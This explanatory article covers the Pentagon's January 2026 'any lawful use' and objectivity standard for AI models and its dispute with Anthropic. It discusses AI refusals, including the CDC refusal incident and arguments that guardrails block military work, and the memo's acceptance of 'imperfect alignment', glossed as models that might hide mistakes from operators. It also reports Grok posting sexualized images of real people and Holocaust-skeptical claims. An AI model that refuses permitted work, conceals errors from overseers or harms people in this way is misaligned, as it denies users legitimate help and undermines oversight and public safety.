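# Hegseth's January 2026 "not woke" standard for military AI models

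## Military AI rules and company limits before 2026

In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, announced that the Pentagon would not use AI models that "won't allow you to fight wars", as Lopez reported in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. His January 9 memorandum told officials to make objectivity a primary criterion in buying models and to include permission for "any lawful use" in every contract for AI services.

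The administration has called the Department of Defense the Department of War since September 2025, and "the Pentagon" refers to the department under either name. The AI in question is mostly large language models (LLMs), programs that learn patterns from large amounts of text, answer questions in ordinary language and can carry out tasks on their own when given access to other software. Private companies build these models and sell them to the military under conditions. By the time Hegseth spoke, the Pentagon had ethical principles for AI and a directive on autonomous weapons, the White House had an order against "woke AI", and at least two developers had Pentagon agreements under usage terms they had written themselves.

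### Where a limit on a model can sit

A developer can put a limit into a model's training, into software that monitors the model's use, or into the contract with the customer.

Developers train a model by reinforcing the answers they want, including refusals of requests such as how to make a nerve agent. A model that has learned to refuse tends to do so wherever it runs, including on a classified network that its developer cannot see. Signing a contract does not change how the model behaves, so a customer who wants different behavior usually needs a different version of the model.

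Software separate from the model monitors activity as it occurs, flags what looks harmful and, in some systems, intervenes to stop it. The developer or the customer can weaken this software or switch it off without retraining the model.

Under a usage policy, the customer agrees not to use the model for certain purposes. If the customer breaks that agreement, the developer has the usual remedies for breach of contract, but the policy alone does not prevent anyone from submitting a prohibited request or getting an answer.

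Anthropic, the company that makes the model Claude, sued the department in 2026. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), dated August 27, describes how these limits applied to the military's version of Claude and sets out the technical facts as undisputed. The commercial version has all three layers. Anthropic trains it to follow human values and intentions more reliably, real-time safeguards can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene, and users accept a usage policy.

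The department has used Claude Gov, the family of models that Anthropic built for national security customers, since March 2025 through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Training makes these models refuse less often, and Anthropic advertised in *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* that they "refuse less when engaging with classified information". Monitoring software records risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic has no access to the scores, and the software cannot intervene or alter what the model does. The court called the usage policy "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and could not directly see what the department did with the model.

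That policy was also looser than the commercial one. By January 2026 it allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some kinds of intelligence collection. The bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare had stayed in place throughout.

Anthropic therefore operated no barrier that would have stopped an officer from breaking either ban, and it would have had no direct way of knowing if one did. The model might have refused the request because of its training, but that is separate from the contract. Hegseth's phrase about models that "won't allow" the military to fight suggests a model that refuses requests, whereas the restrictions that the department and Anthropic were arguing over at the time were contractual promises.

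The government's lawyers referred repeatedly to a 2025 incident in which Claude refused some prompts at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California attributed the refusals to the CDC's use of the commercial model instead of Claude Gov. Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's work. The court found no sign that the CDC considered the limits malicious or even negligent. The court did not specify whether the refusals came from the model's training or from the safeguards around it. Either way, they are weak evidence of how Claude Gov behaved in military use.

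According to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America*, which drew on Semafor's reporting, the FBI, the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement had also objected to a section of Anthropic's usage policy on surveillance and law enforcement. Among other things, it forbids users to track a person's location or communications without consent. The agencies objected to the policy's wording and had no complaint about the quality of the AI's answers.

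### The Pentagon's own rules

The department had set limits on itself well before it objected to anyone else's. In February 2020, during Donald Trump's first term, it adopted five ethical principles for AI in combat and out of it. The Defense Innovation Board, an advisory panel, had spent 15 months drafting them, as the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics* recounts. The principles are single words with a sentence behind each:

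- Responsible: staff exercise appropriate judgment and care, and remain answerable for the AI they develop and use.
- Equitable: the department takes "deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias in AI capabilities".
- Traceable: the relevant personnel understand the technology and how its makers developed it, with methods and data sources that others can audit.
- Reliable: each system has well-defined uses, and testing covers its safety, security and effectiveness in those uses for as long as it is in service.
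- Governable: people can detect unintended consequences and can disengage or deactivate a system that misbehaves.

"Equitable" matters most here because Hegseth singled the word out in January 2026 as what the department was leaving behind. As a political slogan, it is associated with diversity and social justice, but the sentence that defines it is narrower and concerns unintended bias. An image-recognition system that misidentifies vehicles in one landscape because its training pictures all came from another would plausibly count. The sentence does not require a model to favor a group or soften a fact.

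The officers who introduced the principles did not present them as an obstacle to speed, either. Jack Shanahan, the Air Force lieutenant general who then ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, predicted that whichever country put such principles into practice would stay ahead in the field "for many years". He may have been wrong, but the department's official position in 2020 was that principles and speed went together.

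The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, gives program managers specific rules. It took effect on January 25, 2023, replacing a 2012 version. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or the specific groups of targets, that an operator has chosen. For example, a homing missile that a pilot fires at a particular aircraft is semi-autonomous even if it steers itself the whole way.

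The directive's central rule is that a weapon's design must let the people who command and operate it apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force, though it does not define "appropriate". It also requires a set of tests and approvals. It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each strike.

Before an autonomous weapon enters formal development, three senior officials must approve it: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before the military fields it, the policy chief and the Vice Chairman must approve it again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment. (The under secretary for research and engineering during the dispute with Anthropic was Emil Michael, who also conducted the department's side of the negotiation.)

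The reviewers must verify, among other things, that the weapon will finish its attack within the time and area its commander intends, and that it will otherwise break off or ask an operator for more input. They must also see a legal review and plans for realistic testing against an enemy who adapts. Before the military fields the weapon, tests must also show that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behavior.

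The exceptions to senior review are wide. They cover semi-autonomous weapons; human-supervised systems that defend bases, crewed platforms or drones against incoming equipment; and systems that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment. The Deputy Secretary can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, objected to loopholes that had survived from the 2012 text and noted that the directive binds only the Defense Department. The directive therefore does not cover the CIA, which has flown armed drones abroad.

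The directive covers language models only in part. It excludes autonomous cyber capabilities and systems that are not weapons, so a model that summarizes intelligence reports, plans a supply route or conducts a cyberattack by itself would need no review. A model inside a weapon that cues or ranks targets for an operator would count as semi-autonomous as long as the operator still chose the targets. The directive does not cover surveillance, the subject of Anthropic's other ban. The department could say that it already had a demanding process for autonomous weapons, though that process is its own policy, which it can waive or rewrite. It cannot lift a limit in a supplier's contract without the supplier's consent.

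The directive also requires any AI in an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon to be consistent with the 2020 principles, including "equitable", and senior reviewers have to check that it is. After Hegseth disowned that word, McCarter & English's March 2026 guide for government contractors, *Flag On The Field*, still set out all five principles, alongside the new memorandum, as policies that companies selling to the Pentagon had to know.

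### The order against "woke AI"

The other half of Hegseth's standard, the demand for objective models, came from the White House. On July 23, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14319, which the Federal Register published as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). The administration released its AI Action Plan, a general program for American leadership in AI, the same day. At the signing, Trump said Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models", according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

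The order uses the word "woke" only in its title. It targets "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI), which it says includes, in AI, distorting facts about race or sex, manipulating racial or sexual representation in a model's outputs, and incorporating concepts such as critical race theory and unconscious bias. It calls DEI "an existential threat to reliable AI" and gives three examples without naming a company. One model changed the race or sex of popes, Founding Fathers and Vikings when users asked for pictures. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for people of other races. A third told a user that it would be wrong to "misgender" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse.

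All three failures occurred in consumer chatbots or image generators, and none comes from a military setting. The order's critics would have to concede that the first two also show that tuning a model toward a social goal can produce historical nonsense or unequal treatment.

The order derives from these cases two "Unbiased AI Principles" for the LLMs that agencies buy. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to be "truthful in responding to user prompts seeking factual information or analysis", to prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is "incomplete or contradictory". The second, "ideological neutrality", requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate their answers in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers may not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological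 judgments" in outputs unless the user prompted those judgments or can readily access them.

The order tells the budget office to let vendors meet the neutrality principle by being open about ideological judgments, for instance by disclosing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's question. Read literally, the order favors a developer who discloses a slant over one who hides it. Its ban on encoding judgments also covers only deliberate acts. The Pentagon's 2020 principle addressed unintended bias, so on paper the two rules address different problems, and a department could follow both.

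It is unclear whether the order applies to the military. It covers military departments as well as civilian ones, but it also instructs the budget office to make exceptions "as appropriate" for LLMs in national security systems, a legal category for systems used for intelligence work, the command of forces, weapons and similar functions.

The Office of Management and Budget used that power in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), memorandum M-26-04, which came out on December 11, three weeks after the order's 120-day deadline. The memorandum exempts national security systems from its requirements but encourages agencies to follow them there "to the extent practicable". A footnote lists examples of the other policies that govern those systems, including Directive 3000.09 and the Pentagon's Responsible AI strategy, which the department adopted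 to carry out the 2020 principles. The White House was therefore still referring agencies to the old meaning of responsible AI less than a month before Hegseth announced a new one. The exemption also means that the "woke AI" order did not compel Hegseth to apply the standard to the Pentagon's most sensitive systems, as his January memorandum did. The White House had only recommended it for them.

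For everything else, M-26-04 works through contracts:

- Any new solicitation or order for an LLM must include terms on the two principles.
- Agencies should add such terms to existing contracts where practicable, and at the latest before they exercise an option to extend.
- By March 11, 2026 agencies had to update their buying procedures and give staff a way to report outputs that violate the principles.
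- The memorandum lapses after two years unless the budget director decides otherwise.

Agencies are to make the relevant terms "material" to payment so that they can terminate the contract of a vendor that refuses to correct a violation. Under the executive order, the vendor then pays for the model's removal.

Before buying a model, an agency must ask for the developer's acceptable use policy, a summary document on the model or its data (a "card"), guidance for users, and a channel for complaints. It may also ask for more, such as system prompts, the results of bias tests, or any changes made to satisfy a foreign government. The Office of Management and Budget describes an acceptable use policy as a document in which the developer distinguishes appropriate from inappropriate uses of its product, and asks for it as routine paperwork. In December 2025 the White House did not treat having such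 a policy as a sign of bias or a reason to object to the model.

The memorandum lists bias tests only as optional. An agency has to obtain enough information to judge whether a model complies, but it could meet the minimum without asking for any test results. Merve Hickok, who works on AI policy at the Center for AI and Digital Policy, criticized this weakness in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (2026). Hickok argued that the memorandum lets vendors assess themselves and leaves most existing contracts unchanged, although those contracts already covered nearly all the large developers. Hickok's main example was Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. A coalition that included Hickok's organization had told the budget office that Grok violated the order, citing the chatbot's claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa and its use of Holocaust-denial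 talking points. The administration continued to expand Grok's use, including at the Pentagon.

Hickok is an advocate, and a few notorious answers cannot show how often a model goes wrong. But the order's own examples of popes and Vikings are the same kind of evidence, and no stronger. If such incidents justify a rule, they should count against any vendor, whatever its politics. Hickok says the administration had not acted on the incidents involving those notorious answers by March 2026.

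### The 2025 agreements and GenAI.mil

On July 14, 2025, nine days before Trump signed the order, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. According to *CDAO Announces Partnerships with Frontier AI Companies* (2025), the companies would develop "agentic" workflows, in which a model takes actions as well as producing text, for a range of missions.

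Only three of the four awards were new, since OpenAI had won its own in June (Breaking Defense, *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief*, 2025). The $800 million total was a maximum, payable only if the office exercised every option. Even the full amount was small next to the Pentagon's annual budget of roughly a trillion dollars and OpenAI's annualized revenue of $10 billion, so the awards mattered more as a way into the department than as income.

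xAI's place on the list drew comment. Mathews (2025), in *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts*, reported that the company was two years old and had most recently made news when its chatbot praised Hitler. Whatever the CDAO weighed in making the awards, that episode did not disqualify a supplier.

Until 2024, OpenAI's policies forbade all "military and warfare" uses. It then dropped that clause but kept a ban on developing weapons, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI lands $200 million Pentagon contract to develop AI for national security*. When OpenAI (2025) announced its June 2025 agreement with the Pentagon, it said all uses had to be consistent with its usage policies. A spokesperson said in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon tapping OpenAI, other vendors for 'frontier AI' projects* that those policies "prohibit its use for the development or use of weapons". The Pentagon's notice of the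 same award described work in "both warfighting and enterprise domains". Nobody seems to have considered the two statements incompatible in the summer of 2025. Much military work, from logistics to cyber defense, involves no weapons, and the Pentagon was willing to sign with a supplier that had publicly ruled them out.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the Pentagon did not regard the limits on Claude Gov as a security risk before its dispute with Anthropic came to a head. The strongest evidence of this is the Top Secret facility clearance that Anthropic received while its two usage bans were in force. It followed 18 months of vetting by the Pentagon's counterintelligence agency, whose job is to find suppliers who might be dangerous. Claude also received authorization to handle sensitive unclassified data in June 2025, and the two-year CDAO agreement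 followed in July. In August the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government, agreed to make Claude Gov available to all three branches.

Unlike most of these arrangements, which reached specialists, GenAI.mil was meant for the department's whole workforce. The department opened the platform on December 9, 2025, with one product, Google's Gemini for Government, and promised models from other companies later (War Department, 2025). Google Cloud (2025) counted 3 million potential users, both civilian and military. Emil Michael told a conference that day that all of them would have AI on their desktops by the end of the week, and complained that the department had had "very little to show" for the previous five years (DefenseScoop, 2025). The platform handles sensitive but unclassified information. Hegseth called it "a giant step toward mass AI adoption across the department"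 in a message to staff, which Lopez quoted in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*.

A platform that large gave the Pentagon a reason to want the same terms from every supplier and suppliers a reason to accept them. When the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil in the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon said Anthropic would first have to drop all its usage restrictions.

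## What Hegseth said and ordered in January 2026

In January 2026 Hegseth made the Pentagon's demand of Anthropic a rule for every supplier. The rule appears in a six-page memo dated January 9, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026). On January 12 he presented the strategy in a speech at Starbase, the Texas launch site of Elon Musk's SpaceX. The Pentagon released the memo that evening along with two others, one on its data platform and one on its research offices, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon rolls out major reforms of R&D, AI*. The speech was more memorable, but officials have to carry out the memo, and the two differ on what disqualifies a model.

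### The memo's paragraph on "responsible AI"

The standard is one paragraph on the memo's fifth page. Hegseth wrote that he was clarifying "responsible AI" and added the motto "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". He set two requirements for the models the department uses and gave officials three orders.

Hegseth began by writing that DEI and "social ideology" have no place in the department, so it must not use models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with their ability to give "objectively truthful responses". Tuning is further training that a developer uses to shape a model's answers, including its tone and refusals. Every commercial chatbot has gone through some tuning, so a ban on all of it would rule out almost every model the department could buy.

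Hegseth's ban is narrower, applying only where the tuning is ideological and also gets in the way of a truthful answer. A model trained to write "servicemember" instead of "serviceman" would pass as long as its facts were right, but one trained to misreport the injury rates of male and female recruits to favor one side of a political argument would fail. Refusals are harder to classify. A model that declines to help plan an air strike says nothing false, but it also doesn't give the truthful answer the user wanted. Whether the ban covers that model depends on whether training against violence counts as ideology, and Hegseth did not define the word.

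The memo's wording resembles the "truth-seeking" principle in Trump's July 2025 order on "woke AI", but the memo does not cite that order. The order makes allowances for slants that a developer discloses and for partisan answers that a user requests. The memo omits both, so disclosing a slant would not help a developer comply under the memo alone.

Hegseth's other requirement, which concerns contracts, is that the department use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". The word "may" makes this broad, because it includes restrictions that have never prevented a military use. The requirement also doesn't mention ideology, so it applies whether a developer forbids a use because it thinks war is wrong or because its tests show that the model makes too many mistakes at the task. Only the word "lawful" narrows the requirement, and its meaning became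 a central issue in the dispute.

Hegseth then gave three orders:

- The CDAO must establish "benchmarks for model objectivity" as a primary criterion for buying models. It had 90 days, until April 9.
- The Under Secretary of War for Acquisition and Sustainment, Mike Duffey, must put standard "any lawful use" language into any contract through which the department buys AI services. Duffey had 180 days, until July 8.
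- The CDAO must also bring all the department's existing AI guidance into line with the memo. Hegseth set no date for this.

The work therefore fell to two parts of the Pentagon. The CDAO operates under Emil Michael, according to DefenseScoop's *'Accelerate like hell'* (2026), while Duffey runs the department's purchasing side. Hegseth announced in the Starbase speech that Cameron Stanley would lead the CDAO, so the official responsible for writing the objectivity test was new to the job when the 90 days began.

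The order to Duffey covers "any" contract and does not distinguish new contracts from those already in force. If it covered existing contracts, the department would have to renegotiate the CDAO awards that four companies won in 2025.

The order to revise existing guidance is the vaguest of the three. Hegseth did not mention the 2020 ethical principles or Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons in the memo, and he repealed neither, so an officer could not have told from it which older rules would survive the CDAO's revision. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) warned of possible confusion, with some commanders still applying the old expectations about human control and others ignoring them. The article called the existing standard "meaningful human control", whereas the directive's phrase is "appropriate levels of human judgment", but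 the concern applies with either phrase.

### The standard as Hegseth spoke it

Responsible AI was the fifth of six "new rules" in Hegseth's speech. The others covered speed, bureaucratic obstacles, computing power, talent and data. According to the Department of War's transcript, *Remarks by Secretary of War Pete Hegseth at SpaceX*, he defined responsible AI as "objectively truthful AI capabilities" that the department employs "securely" and within the laws that govern it. He added, "We will not employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars." He said the department would judge models "on this standard alone", meaning they must be factually accurate, relevant to the mission and "without ideological constraints that limit lawful military applications". He also said the department's AI would "not be woke" and that the department was not building "chatbots for an Ivy League faculty lounge".

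Some of these criteria describe a model and others describe the people using it. A developer can try to make a model truthful, but it cannot make an officer use the model lawfully and can only partly ensure that the officer uses it securely. Hegseth did not define "securely", and the memo's paragraph on responsible AI does not contain the word. That paragraph also omits mission relevance, but in another passage Hegseth ordered the CDAO to measure how much staff use AI systems and how the systems affect missions. Those figures are to be the main basis for decisions about future funding.

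In the memo, Hegseth used "ideological" to describe a model's tuning, and referred separately to usage policies that may limit lawful military applications. In the speech, his phrase about ideological constraints combined the two by applying the word to limits on use.

Taken literally, the spoken standard was easier to meet than the memo's. A company that banned a use because its model was too unreliable could defend the ban as a technical constraint under the spoken standard, but the ban would fail under the memo whatever the reason for it. In practice, the spoken standard was harder on developers because it treated their restrictions as political and left little room to discuss reliability.

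The memo also has no counterpart to the speech's best-known line, about models that "won't allow you to fight wars". Hegseth's written orders dealt with truthfulness and contract terms, not refusals. The CDAO could have decided to count refusals in its objectivity benchmarks, but the memo didn't tell it to.

Lawyers for defense contractors nonetheless expected the standard to apply to the models themselves. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies that sell to the Pentagon, advised clients to prepare for "any lawful use" expectations "around model behavior". It expected tension with the safety guardrails and acceptable-use policies common in commercial AI, and said that companies might need a separate product line for the military. Anthropic already offered a separate product, Claude Gov, but it had not satisfied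 the department.

The speech was also more absolute than the memo. Hegseth said that the new meaning of responsible AI applied "effective immediately", although he had given his officials three months to write the test and six to change the contracts. He called it the only standard for judging models, although in the memo objectivity is one of at least two primary criteria. He also dismissed "equitable AI", along with "DEI and social justice infusions". The memo attacks DEI but never uses the word "equitable". In the speech, Hegseth therefore rejected one of the department's five ethical principles, but he did not change its written definition, which concerns unintended bias.

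Hegseth did not mention usage policies, contract language or objectivity benchmarks at Starbase. Neither did the Department of War's press release of the same day, *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*, which promised to "eradicate woke DEI from our AI capabilities". The department's news service described the speech even more loosely. Lopez wrote that responsible AI now meant AI that understands the department's mission to be warfighting and not the advancement of an ideology, which left out truthfulness. Someone who followed only the speech and the official coverage would have thought the policy was about political bias. The memo contained the demand with the most serious consequences for developers, that they give up their limits on use.

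### Speed and "imperfect alignment"

Most of the memo is about adopting AI quickly. Hegseth ordered the department to become an "AI-first" force and listed seven projects to lead the way, each run by one person who reports monthly. Two of them serve office work: GenAI.mil, which he wanted to offer models at every classification level, and a program to build AI agents for routine business. The others are closer to combat. Swarm Forge pairs elite units with technology companies to try out new ways of fighting with and against AI. Agent Network develops agents that help manage battles "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. The standard for responsible AI therefore applied to systems that might help choose what to attack as well as to office chatbots.

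The memo's test of truthfulness suits the chatbots better than the agents. It concerns a model's responses to "user prompts", and a prompt such as "How many tanks does this brigade have?" has a correct answer. An agent that proposes a plan of attack is giving advice, which can be bad without containing a false statement.

Hegseth also told the CDAO to arrange with AI companies to get their latest models to the department within 30 days of public release. This, too, was to be "a primary procurement criterion", and the memo does not specify which criterion takes priority if a new model arrives on time but does badly on objectivity. The two conflict in practice because the CDAO would have a month to test each new model for objectivity while other officials checked its security and installed it. A developer that prepared a separate military version, as Holland & Knight suggested some might, would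 have to do that work in the same month.

In the memo, Hegseth also treated testing as a possible source of delay. He listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the areas where officials had to eliminate "blockers", and he told Michael to set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that could waive any requirement not found in a statute. In the speech, he called the board a "SWAT team". The 2020 principles and Directive 3000.09 are department policies, so under the memo's wording the board could waive parts of them. Hegseth named no particular rule, so it is unclear whether he had them in mind.

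In the memo's passage on speed, Hegseth told the department to accept that the dangers of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In AI research, "alignment" means getting a system to pursue what people intend. An imperfectly aligned model might follow the letter of an order while defeating its purpose, or hide a mistake from its operator. Albergotti (2026) reported in *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth jabs Anthropic over safety policies* that AI safety advocates, some of them at Anthropic, were concerned that the memo's sentences on alignment and usage policies seemed to gloss over guardrails.

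Hegseth may have used "alignment" in the ordinary sense of getting officials to agree with one another. The surrounding text is about cycle times and adoption rates, and in the speech he made the same point just after complaining about committees that take months or years. The AI research sense seems likelier in a strategy about advanced AI models, but neither text makes clear which he meant. If he did mean the models, he set no limit on how imperfect they could be. The sentence applies equally to a program that sorts invoices and to one that ranks targets, although tolerating a fault would have very different consequences in each.

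### Grok and the outcry over its images

Hegseth announced in the speech that xAI's Grok would join Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil and "go live later this month". Musk had introduced Hegseth, who thanked him for "leaning forward with us". Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Slams Risk-Averse Defense Culture in Starbase Visit* (2026) described the visit as new evidence that Musk had regained the White House's favor after a falling-out the year before.

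Grok was then at the center of an international scandal because users of X, Musk's social network, had been asking it to alter photographs of real people so that they appeared in bikinis or sexual poses, and it had been posting the results. Malaysia and Indonesia had blocked Grok by the Monday of the speech, and Britain's online safety regulator announced an investigation that day, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon is embracing Musk's Grok AI chatbot as it draws global outcry*. The Pentagon did not immediately answer questions about the problem.

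Estimates of its scale came out ten days later. The New York Times (2026) found that Grok had posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days and conservatively estimated that at least 41 percent of the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualized images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit that campaigns against online abuse, also included images of men and children. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reported that the group examined a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok made over 11 days, and estimated that about 3 million were sexualized, including some 23,000 of children. Both totals are extrapolations that count different things over different periods, so the gap between them doesn't mean that either is wrong. X restricted the feature on January 14, two days after Hegseth spoke.

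The scandal exposed a gap in the standard Hegseth had just announced. He had objected to models that refuse too much, but Grok had produced images it should have refused to make. Fake pictures of real people in bikinis don't make a model less "mission relevant" or show that its written answers are inaccurate. Of the criteria in the speech, only the requirement to act within the law plainly bears on such images, and it covers the department's own use of a model, not other customers' use. A buyer who judged models "on this standard alone" would have had little reason to count the scandal against Grok.

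Some of Grok's earlier antisemitic posts were false statements of fact. Six Democrats in the U.S. Senate (2026) raised them in a letter to Hegseth on February 9, which said that in the summer of 2025 Grok had produced posts skeptical that six million Jews died in the Holocaust. The Holocaust is one of the best-documented events of the twentieth century, so such posts fail any definition of objective truth. The senators asked whether the department had reviewed these incidents before the announcement, and whether it had compared Grok with other systems. They also asked how it would protect service members' data, and whether X or SpaceX, which had just acquired xAI, would be able to see what military staff typed into the chatbot. They requested answers by March 2.

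Hegseth announced Grok before the CDAO's objectivity benchmarks were due on April 9, although he had made those benchmarks a primary criterion for buying models. Officials may have evaluated Grok in some other way before the announcement, but he described no such evaluation at Starbase.

On March 15, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), another Democrat, wrote to Hegseth with concerns about a reported decision to let xAI into classified systems despite objections from several federal agencies, including the National Security Agency.

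Grok was due on GenAI.mil in January but went live there seven months late, on August 31, the same day as a military version of OpenAI's ChatGPT. The Department of War cleared Grok for sensitive but unclassified information and suggested uses such as market research and supply chain management. The department did not mention the January date or explain the delay in its announcement. *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access to* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) noted that Claude was still absent from the platform.

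### First reactions

Hegseth named no company when he spoke of models that would not let the military fight. Four days later, Albergotti quoted one anonymous person familiar with Hegseth's thinking as saying that he had specifically meant Anthropic. Hegseth's choice of partners is consistent with that account. Four developers had won CDAO awards the previous summer, but by early 2026 he was highlighting only Google and xAI, according to an Associated Press report carried by PBS. If the source was right, Hegseth was disparaging the only one of the four whose AI was then approved for classified military networks, where he wanted every developer's models to be used.

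Anthropic declined to comment to Albergotti, who wrote that the company considered itself responsible for ensuring that nobody pushes its models beyond their capabilities, especially in operations that could kill people. Some of its staff feared that the military would trust the models too much and make deadly mistakes. The military held that it should decide how to use AI, as it does with any other weapon or technology it buys. An anonymous defense official said the department would deploy only models "free from ideological constraints that limit lawful military applications". The official was repeating the wording of Hegseth's speech, which concerned ideology and did not address the fear that the models were too unreliable for such uses.

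Mieke Eoyang, deputy assistant secretary of defense for cyber policy under President Joe Biden, supported Hegseth's complaint about refusals, telling Politico that public AI models might not suit military use. Eoyang argued that their guardrails discourage violence, while the Pentagon has to plan for lethal force. This argument is practical and doesn't mention "woke" AI. It also favors building versions for the military, as Anthropic had done, more than removing limits from contracts.

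Other favorable comments were mostly about the wider reforms. Mike Brown, a former director of the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, said he was "very enthused" about how Hegseth's changes fit together. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, approved of treating AI like electricity, as something many systems need, instead of as a separate program. But in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What to Watch as Pentagon Implements AI, Innovation Reforms*, Clark also asked how the military would know whether a model's results were accurate enough to base decisions on, which the strategy did not discuss. Jack Shanahan, who had introduced the 2020 principles, commented to Breaking Defense on the organization chart but not on the new meaning of responsible AI. He said the plans looked "pretty good on paper" but that he expected friction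 between the reorganized offices.

News outlets disagreed about how much had changed. Defense One objected that the memo did not mention the ethical use of AI, but found that it had much in common with the Biden administration's 2023 strategy, which had also urged the military to adopt commercial models quickly. DefenseScoop and the Associated Press stressed the contrast with Biden. In late 2024, his administration had told national security agencies to expand their use of advanced AI but had prohibited certain uses, such as automating the deployment of nuclear weapons. The Associated Press could not establish whether those prohibitions still applied. The two views are compatible because both administrations wanted to adopt the models quickly, but Biden's rules also prohibited specific uses, while Hegseth's memo referred only to what is lawful.

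Mark Dalton, technology policy director at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, gave the most detailed criticism of the paragraph itself. Part of his criticism was that the "any lawful use" language would let contractors use intelligence data for any lawful purpose, which is a doubtful reading. In context, the phrase concerns what the department may do with a supplier's model and gives the supplier no right to the department's data.

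Dalton's point about objectivity is stronger. He said in R Street Institute's *Tech leader* that military AI does need to be factually accurate, but that the memo "conflates legitimate technical needs with political positioning" and that 90 days was an unrealistic deadline for writing the benchmarks. He asked what objectivity would mean for a model assessing an adversary's intentions or recommending which targets to strike first.

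## Factual accuracy and objectivity as buying criteria

Hegseth gave the CDAO 90 days to write benchmarks for "model objectivity" but did not define the term. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, which lets a buyer compare models. Whoever writes one has to decide what counts as a failure, and Hegseth's standard combines false answers, political slant and refusals, which are three different failures.

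Suppose an officer asks a model how far a certain missile can fly. Giving the wrong range would be a factual error, and declining to answer because the question is about weapons would be a refusal. Slant would be more likely to appear if the officer asked whether the United States should sell the missile to an ally and the model listed several arguments against the sale and none in favor, though every statement in its answer could be true.

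### An invented example

In a hypothetical test, the Pentagon asks two models the same 100 factual questions. Model A answers all of them and gets 85 right. Model B refuses 20 and gets 76 of the other 80 right.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 85 | 76 |
| Wrong answers | 15 | 4 |
| Refusals | 0 | 20 |
| Right answers as a share of all questions | 85% | 76% |
| Right answers as a share of answers given | 85% | 95% |

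Which model a buyer chooses depends on the score used. Model A answers more questions correctly, 85 to 76, but a higher share of the answers model B gives are correct, 95 percent to 85 percent.

A combined score could give one point for a right answer, nothing for a refusal and a penalty for a wrong answer. With a one-point penalty, B beats A by 72 to 70. The two tie at a penalty of about 0.82 points, and A wins below that. The right penalty depends on how serious a mistake would be for the user. An analyst who checks every answer would lose only a few minutes to a wrong one and might prefer A. An officer who has to act at once would probably prefer B, unless the 20 questions B refused were the ones about weapons.

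None of these scores would show whether a model's errors lean one way. A's 15 errors are ordinary mistakes if they show no pattern, but if 14 of them overstate the enemy's strength, the model has a bias that could mislead a commander, even though the bias isn't partisan.

### Tests of factual accuracy

Some tests count wrong answers and abstentions separately. SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that OpenAI released in 2024, sorts responses into correct, incorrect and not attempted. In a September 2025 post on why language models make things up, OpenAI gave the results for two of its smaller models. The older one, o4-mini, got 24 percent right and 75 percent wrong, and declined to answer 1 percent. The newer one, GPT-5-thinking-mini, got 22 percent right and 26 percent wrong, and declined to answer 52 percent. A ranking by correct answers would put o4-mini ahead, even though it made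 nearly three times as many errors. OpenAI chose hard questions on purpose, so neither model would do this badly in ordinary use.

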